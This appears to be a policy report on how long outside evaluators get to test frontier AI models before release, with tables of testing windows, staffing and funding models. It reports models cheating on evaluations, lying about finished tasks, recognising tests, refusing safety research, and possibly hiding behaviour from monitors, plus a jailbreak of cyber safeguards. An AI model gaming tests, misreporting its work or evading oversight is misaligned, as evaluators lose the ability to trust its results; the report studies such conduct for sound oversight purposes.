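Long attempts at hard tasks take calendar time as well as compute, and people have to prepare the tasks and interpret the results. Supporters of a fixed minimum period believe that evaluators with more time find dangers that those with less miss. Supporters of a short final check reply that well-prepared evaluators need only days.

### How long evaluators have had

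Published reports count an evaluator's time in different ways. According to Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR got its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR therefore had 28 days before the release but only 22 before it shared results, and it describes the evaluation as three weeks of work. The gap between access and testing time can be proportionally wider. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, had a one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5 that included "at least 2–3 days" of attacks on the model.

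Chen drafted the list with Claude Opus 4.6, made spot checks and corrections, and advises readers to check the original documents. In the table below, the testing details for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 come from the developers' system cards, and most of the other figures come from Chen. A dash means the source gives no length.

| Model | Released | Evaluator | First access to release | Testing time |
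|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruiting began about 7 months before | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | External groups | – | "A number of weeks" of access |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Outside testers, as a group | About 10 weeks | – |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | METR | 15 days | 12 days |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 9 days | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | – | About a week |
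| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | – | 7 days of access |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | – | 15 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 28 days | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | 7 days | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | – | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | At least 11 days | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | – | 3 working days |
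| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Apollo Research | 12 days | – |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | – | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | METR | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | SecureBio, Irregular | – | – |

Testing times fell sharply between the earliest models and late 2024 and have shown no clear trend since. The 11 timed evaluations since September 2024 had a median length of about eight days. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from 6 or 12 days for the o1 models to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks. AISI's time with Anthropic's models rose from less than a week to eight days, then fell to three working days. In this period, only METR's access to GPT-5 lasted as long as the 20 business days in the EU Code, and METR shared its preliminary results before those 20 days had passed.

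Part of the early drop in testing time may come from how developers counted it. The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-4o cover whole campaigns, and an individual tester may have had far less time. The GPT-4o campaign also continued for about six weeks after the launch. For METR's work on o3, OpenAI's system card gives 15 days, while METR's report gives three weeks. These figures would agree if OpenAI counted working days.

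The timed entries end in April 2026, so they cannot show whether windows have shortened since. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve, METR (2026) lists the model versions it received but not how long it had them. OpenAI called its work on GPT-5.6 its "most extensive evaluation period yet", which could mean more days, more testers or more automated tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes what Irregular and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found in the model, but gives no dates for their work. The unreported windows could have been long or short, though a developer has more reason to publicise a long one.

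### What testers have told reporters

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. GPT-4 went through six months of testing, while testers of o3 had days, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved said the work had become less thorough and had too few resources. OpenAI had promised tests in which experts fine-tune a model to see how much it could help with, for example, biological weapons, but had run them only on older, weaker models. One current tester called the shorter schedule "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

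The newspaper also reported that testers found some of GPT-4's problems only after two months. This is the most direct evidence that a short window can miss problems, but testers were still inventing their methods then, and a team with today's tools might have found the same problems in a week. The comparison with o3 is also loose, because it compares the length of the whole GPT-4 testing campaign with the time that some individual testers had for o3. METR had 15 days with o3, well over the "less than a week" that others described.

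In July 2026, testers made similar complaints to Axios about short windows and shared connections. If four teams share one connection's capacity equally, each can run only as much in eight days as it could run alone in two. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes both problems to access being voluntary. Evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies, so they can't easily insist on another week.

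### When the window shaped the result

The clearest example is Apollo Research's work on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave Apollo early checkpoints on 24 and 26 January 2026 and released the model on 5 February. According to Chen, Apollo has indicated that its testing time was shorter than the gap between those dates. Its preliminary tests found no severe misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was being tested, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Apollo decided that it could learn much more only by developing new experiments, which it expected to take significant time. It therefore gave no formal assessment and asked readers not to treat its work as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

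AISI had only three working days with a snapshot of the same model but still reported results. It already had a set of tests for whether a model would sabotage AI safety research, and it found no sabotage. Opus 4.6 refused to help with such research in 26% of interactions, compared with about 60% for the two earlier models AISI used for comparison. But AISI gave much the same warning as Apollo. When it showed the model one conversation from a test and one from real use, the model identified the test 80% of the time. Three days were enough to run prepared tests and compare the results with older models, but the results did not settle whether the model would behave the same way outside a test.

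Chen quotes METR's own caveats that it did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet "in a single week" and that its work on o3 took "only three weeks".

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows what can go wrong even with a mature set of tests. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon at a 50% success rate then depended on how METR treated these attempts:

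| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR does not blame the problem on a lack of time, but it believes the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat. A team with spare weeks could rewrite the instructions, repair the tasks and run everything again.

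More time would not have answered METR's other main question, which is whether future models will learn to hide bad behaviour from OpenAI's monitoring. METR says a traditional pre-release test cannot settle this, because answering it requires deep access to the company's internal systems. An evaluator with only ordinary query access could test a model for six months without finding the answer.

In a third case, AISI found a flaw quickly but could not confirm the fix. Its experts took six hours to develop an attack on GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI says it then strengthened the safeguards, but that a configuration problem in the version it sent prevented AISI from checking the final setup. It also says other outside testers found that the final setup blocked all the serious attacks they had verified. Transformer's *GPT-5.5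 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public had to take OpenAI's word for it. The system card attributes the missed check to the configuration and not the schedule, though delaying the launch would have allowed AISI to try again. An evaluation window therefore needs time for a repair and a second test, even if evaluators find a fault on the first day.

### Work that more compute cannot shorten

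Adding machines lets a tester run a thousand questions at once but does much less to speed up building new tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a skilled person 16 hours or more. If a model solves 3 of those 5, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar tasks it could solve runs from about 15% to 95%. Repeating the five tasks a hundred times would precisely measure how well the model does on them but reveal little about other long tasks.

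Evaluators also have to time human experts on each new task. If METR wanted 50 more 16-hour tasks and timed three experts on each, the work would take 2,400 hours, or six weeks for ten experts working 40 hours a week. Hiring more experts would shorten this, but a 16-hour task would still take each expert at least two ordinary working days.

Harder cybersecurity tasks may also require software flaws that nobody has published. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a test built on serious flaws of this kind. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, before the cost of building tasks around them.

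Reading transcripts takes skilled people too. In one OpenAI test, a model had to pick out which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that exactly one would. When OpenAI analysed the transcripts, it found that some checkpoints had worked this out from a setting whose name included "single_true". This contributed to its decision to retire the test. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, manual review uncovered rare cases where the model gave substantial help with making explosives because the request used scientific language. Many developers already let AI systems do the first reading, but a person still has to decide whether an odd transcript shows a dangerous model or a broken test.

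Laboratory trials are the slowest because participants have to learn and repeat procedures, and biological samples take time to grow. A randomised trial of AI help for laboratory novices ran from June to August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. By then, OpenAI had released GPT-5, and Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. None of the windows in the table from September 2024 onwards would have been long enough for the trial itself, let alone the analysis. Developers can run such trials from time to time and use cheaper tests to judge whether newer models are more helpful, but as the trial ages, their conclusions depend more on the cheaper tests.

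### Whether preparation makes days enough

Evaluators can do much of the slow work before a model arrives. For one test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used unpublished data from an experiment in which viruses and the genetic material of bacteria evolved together for 30 days, with samples sequenced daily. OpenAI gave the model the results up to a certain day and asked which mutations would appear next. Because the experiment was already finished, the test needed only computing time.

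The best argument for a short window comes from OpenAI. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, responded to the Financial Times account by saying the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI pointed to its automated tests and said the checkpoints it gave to testers were nearly identical to the final models. Some later evidence supports him. AISI confirmed that its findings on an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 also appeared to hold for the final model. In Apollo's existing tests, GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

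Prepared experts can also establish a severe danger quickly. When OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could break into a widely used browser without human guidance, the model built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so they asked the model to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The two runs took less than two days in total, and OpenAI concluded that the model had reached OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity. If the model had failed in that time, the result would have been much weaker evidence that it was safe.

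Preparation has two weaknesses. The first is that tests become too easy as models improve. In April 2026, OpenAI used four sets of cybersecurity tests on GPT-5.5, and by September it had retired three of them. Another test, on finding errors in laboratory procedures, needed PhD scientists to write 156 questions and 12 other experts to set a human baseline. GPT-6 Astra scored 48%, compared with 36% for an expert at the 80th percentile, and OpenAI is considering retiring that test too. If a replacement takes longer to build than it stays difficult for models, evaluators will often have to use outdated tests on new models.

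The second weakness is that evaluators cannot prepare for behaviour they have not anticipated. The useful short evaluations mostly answered questions that evaluators already knew how to ask. When a model recognised the tests or cheated on them, Apollo and METR could not resolve the problem without running new experiments or repairing tasks. Earlier access to checkpoints would help only if the problem appears early and the later model remains similar. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 over eight days and still planned to repeat its work because the released model was slightly different.

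Days are therefore probably enough for a modest upgrade when the existing tests still work. Evaluators need weeks when the tests stop working, and they usually discover the problem only after they start. A sensible schedule could begin with a short window and extend it automatically if an evaluator reports that its tests no longer produce meaningful results. For Opus 4.6, Apollo's report would have triggered the extension.

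### How to measure the value of extra time

The published cases cannot show how much more evaluators would have found with more time, because the models, teams and access all differ. A controlled comparison could measure this by having several teams of similar skill test the same model with the same access. The organisers would randomly assign each team 5 days, 20 days, or 5 days with four times the staff and compute. Reviewers who did not know which group had written each report would judge whether any of its findings should have changed the release decision.

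If the third group found as much as the 20-day group, money could replace calendar time. If it found no more than the ordinary 5-day group, the limit would be the work that people and models have to do in sequence. In a cheaper version, one team would submit sealed reports after 5, 10 and 20 days. But a team that knows it has 20 days may spend the first 5 building tools, so its first report would understate what a 5-day evaluation can find.

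To avoid delaying a launch, the organisers could use public models that the teams had not tested before. They would need a fair number of them, because even if the longer window added nothing important for ten models, it could still matter for up to 26% of models, at 95% confidence.

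## Who pays for evaluations and whether capacity can match releases

A longer evaluation window is useful only if evaluators have the people, compute and access to use it. The UK's AISI could probably staff 20-day windows for most frontier releases. Its American counterpart would struggle to do so, and neither can be sure of getting access to a model before its launch.

### Budgets and staff

The American centre, called CAISI until recently, is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received the same amount in each of the last three fiscal years.

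The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a budget of £66 million a year, or about $89 million at October 2026 exchange rates. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put AISI's budget at almost six times that of CAISI, its American counterpart, after adding half of a two-year, $10 million loan to CAISI's budget. It also reported that AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

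AISI has over 100 technical employees and priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Those machines can run simulated networks, AI judges and open-weight models, but not a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI keeps that model's weights, so evaluators have to use OpenAI's servers.

AISI's funding is also more predictable than CAISI's, which depends on what Congress approves each year. The UK's 2025 Spending Review gave AISI £240 million (Civil Service World, *Spending Review*). In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million but did not say over what period (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If AISI spends the new money over three years, its yearly budget will rise by about 60%.

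The extra money comes at a difficult time for AISI. Several employees have gone on sick leave because of stress, and the tight schedule for testing unreleased models has hurt morale, according to Kommersant, citing the Financial Times. The government is also disbanding AISI's parent department. The peer Lionel Tarassenko told the House of Lords that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or three generations of frontier models, Computer Weekly reported.

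CAISSI has had more serious trouble. In April 2026, the White House removed the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute now fills in. In June, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. Some observers hope the move will bring the centre more money and influence, while critics fear officials will soften its findings to please the industry.

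The EU AI Office mainly has to read evaluation reports, because the Code of Practice leaves most testing to developers and external evaluators. If two people spent three weeks on each of 29 reports a year, the work would occupy about four full-time employees. The reviewers would need technical skill, but a late review would not by itself delay a launch.

Independent evaluators work with much smaller teams. Apollo's study at OpenAI takes six people for four months. Similar studies at all five leading developers at once would need 30 people with the same rare skills.

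### How many teams a 20-day minimum needs

Epoch AI's September list includes 18 models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in the first seven and a half months of 2026, a rate of about 29 a year. A team that works 220 days a year and spends 20 on each model can test 11. Testing all 29 therefore requires:

29 × 20 = 580 team-days, or 580 / 220 ≈ 2.6 teams

The result depends on what counts as a release. The 18 models came out on 13 dates, or about 21 a year. The five leading developers together make roughly 19 benchmark advances a year. The table shows how many fully occupied teams each count would require.

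| Releases a year | 10-day window | 20-day window | 40-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 (benchmark advances, five developers) | 0.9 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 21 (launch dates, OpenAI and Anthropic) | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 29 (models, OpenAI and Anthropic) | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| 58 (twice as many models) | 2.6 | 5.3 | 10.5 |

If a team has eight specialists, AISI could fill three teams with about a quarter of its technical staff. Most of the rest could continue its research on safeguards, alignment and the effects of AI on society. On these averages, AISI appears to have easily enough staff for a certification-style minimum.

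### When several models arrive at once

Developers do not space their launches evenly. Between 1 and 3 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

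If one evaluator had to test all seven models before launch, some of the testing would overlap. For simplicity, we treat the first four models as due on 1 September and ignore public holidays. The 20-day windows for those four would open on 4 August and the windows for the other three on 25 August, so all seven would be in testing together for a week.

With only three teams, one of the first four models would wait until 1 September for a team and launch on 29 September, four weeks late. The other two teams could start on the second group on 1 September and finish two of those models a week late. The last model would get a team on 29 September and launch on 27 October, five weeks late.

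| Teams | Window | Models delayed | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 days | 4 of 7 | 5 weeks |
| 5 | 20 days | 2 of 7 | 1 week |
| 7 | 20 days | None | None |
| 3 | 10 days | 2 of 7 | 2 weeks |
| 4 | 10 days | None | None |

Halving the window would therefore halve the work per model and also keep the two groups from overlapping. Proportional testing would help too. For example, if a quick check showed that Gemini 3.8 Flash was well below every threshold, the team testing it could move to another model within days.

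September was an unusually busy month, but an evaluator with just enough teams for the average would often run short even if launches came at random. Telephone engineers have a formula for this problem, named after the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang. If a is the average number of teams needed and m is the number available, the share of models that arrive when every team is busy is:

(aᵐ/m!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵐ/m!)

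The formula assumes the evaluator turns away models that arrive when every team is busy, instead of making them wait. With a = 2.6, three teams would turn away about 30% of models, five about 8%, and seven about 1%. These figures could be too low, since developers watch each other's schedules and real launches may cluster more than random ones.

Seven teams would spend only about 38% of their working days on pre-release tests. Evaluators need long periods between launches to build harder tasks, measure how long tasks take human experts, and retest models already in use. If their teams are always busy with the next launch, they can't do this work, and their tests soon become too easy.

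Seven teams of eight would need 56 specialists, over half of AISI's technical staff. CAISI could probably staff at most about four such teams, even if its employees did nothing else.

AISI's budget divided by 100 technical employees is about $890,000 per person, including compute, grants and other staff. At that rate, seven teams cost roughly $50 million a year. If token prices stay constant, longer tasks could add between $5 million and $19 million within two years, counting only one cyber evaluation for each of the 29 models.

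Even this rough estimate could help American lawmakers. A House bill, H.R. 9363, would give CAISSI $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million, but he withdrew a proposal for that amount, partly because nobody could say exactly what CAISSI would need. By this estimate, $20 million would be far too little for seven teams, while $100 million would leave money for more tests, compute and research.

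### Access to models and test material

An evaluator with enough staff may still be unable to finish its tests over a shared, rate-limited connection. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, with ten attempts at each and a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt. If every attempt used its full budget, the test would need 50 billion tokens. At 10,000 tokens a second, this would take 58 days, about twice as long as a window of 20 working days (28 calendar days). Sharing the connection with other evaluators would make the test take even longer.

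Many attempts end early, so the real figure would be lower. Even so, hiring another team would not help while the connection is the bottleneck. A rule on minimum test time should therefore also set a minimum rate of access for each evaluator.

Realistic test material is also expensive. The 20 unpublished software flaws priced earlier would cost $1 million to $2 million, or 10% to 20% of CAISSI's yearly budget. According to Axios, one developer dismissed the problem and told Chris Canal of EquiStamp that its model could find new flaws on the open internet. That would save money, but it is a poor idea so soon after the Hugging Face breach because a model with unknown abilities would be searching other people's systems for weaknesses.

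CAISSI gets some material through a partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations for governments and businesses. The first result is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. Experts wrote the questions, and Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on them. The best model answered about 67% correctly. Models answered most of the questions even when they recognised the possible danger.

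CAISSI chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale supplied much of the expertise and labour. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. Its head of policy told FedScoop, in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, that the company could easily repeat the process in other subjects. But the partnership began in February 2025 and DualChem is its first benchmark, so evaluators need such contracts in place well before they need the tests.

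Developers also control whether testing happens. The Associated Press notes that OpenAI and Anthropic can limit independent evaluators' access and forgo their evaluations. CAISI has little more power than these evaluators. According to Transformer, neither the developers nor other parts of the US government have to act on its findings. It tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, but its work seems to have had little influence on that decision.

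### Testing in the United States before the UK

AISI's access has become less reliable since spring. In April 2026, it was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. By September, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI a chance to test it. AISI's director said nobody outside the United States had access. AISI did, however, test GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

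Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their 22 September models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. ITPro asked both companies to confirm the request, but neither had replied by the time it published.

American officials have some reason to test a model before the UK does. Fewer people then have early access to a model that could be dangerous if stolen or misused, and the UK team could start from the American findings. But testing in sequence takes much longer. Executive Order 14409 allows up to 30 days for the American review, and a 20-business-day test in the UK would add 28 calendar days. Together they could take up to 58 of the 78 days in OpenAI's median gap between benchmark advances, whereas both teams could finish in 30 if they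 worked at the same time.

The developer may not wait for the second review. If it launches when the American tests finish, AISI can test the model only after the public is using it, so the UK's larger staff and budget do not help with the release decision.

Pooling their teams would use both institutes' capacity better. Suppose each has three teams and tests half of the 29 models. By Erlang's formula, each would turn away about 11% of its models, sometimes while the other had a free team. If they pooled their six teams and sent each new model to whichever team was free, they would turn away about 3%. Each government would have to trust the other's results, and both institutes should probably still run their own tests on the most dangerous models.

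### Public money, fees, auditors and credits

Evaluators also need funding that rises as developers release more models. A public budget protects them from pressure by the companies they test, but it adjusts slowly. CAISI received the same $10 million three years in a row, and a House procedural rule blocked lawmakers' attempt to authorise more than $20 million. The UK has increased AISI's funding faster. Public money can also bring political pressure, as CAISI's silence since June suggests.

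Funding from developer fees could adjust faster. Suppose a public evaluator needs $50 million a year to test 29 models from five developers. Following the split in the FDA's drug fees, a charge on each release could raise 20% of the total, and a yearly charge on each developer could raise the rest. Developers would pay about $345,000 per release, plus $8 million each per year. If a model costs $50 million to $100 million to train, the release fee would be at most 0.7% of that cost.

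If the number of releases doubled at those rates, the evaluator would have twice the work but only 20% more money. Raising all $50 million from release fees would solve this, but each release would then cost $1.7 million. Developers could cut their fees by calling a new model an update, and the evaluator would lose income in a year with few releases. A large yearly fee that rises automatically when developers release more models would avoid both problems. The evaluator should receive the same amount whether or not it approves a model, and a public body should set the fees so that developers cannot bargain over them.

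Developers can also hire auditors directly. Capacity then adjusts fastest to the workload, since a company with an extra model can pay for an extra audit. But an auditor that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient, because the developer can switch firms after a harsh report. The draft Great American AI Act would have CAISSI license and oversee independent auditors. Frontier developers would need an auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Licensing should keep out unqualified firms. The agency could also assign auditors and set their fees to reduce the pressure to please clients.

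More money does not immediately produce more evaluators, whoever provides it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that people with the necessary skills can easily earn more in the private sector. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly to companies. Kratsios wants CAISSI to attract specialists for limited "tours of duty". These appointments might fill gaps quickly, but specialists who expect to return to a developer may hesitate to anger it.

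Compute credits let an evaluator use a developer's models without paying, which saves money where costs are growing fastest. The credits also cost the developer less than their listed value. For the UK's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which will look for biological threats, OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in credits, twice the £100 million the government is investing.

An evaluator risks becoming dependent on credits that a developer can withdraw. Hatheway argues that relying on companies for compute already influences which questions researchers study. Credits also cover only the developer's own models, so the evaluator still needs cash for staff, test material and independent computing. A government could remove much of the risk by requiring developers to give approved evaluators a set amount of free use for every release and forbidding developers to withdraw it after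 a bad result.
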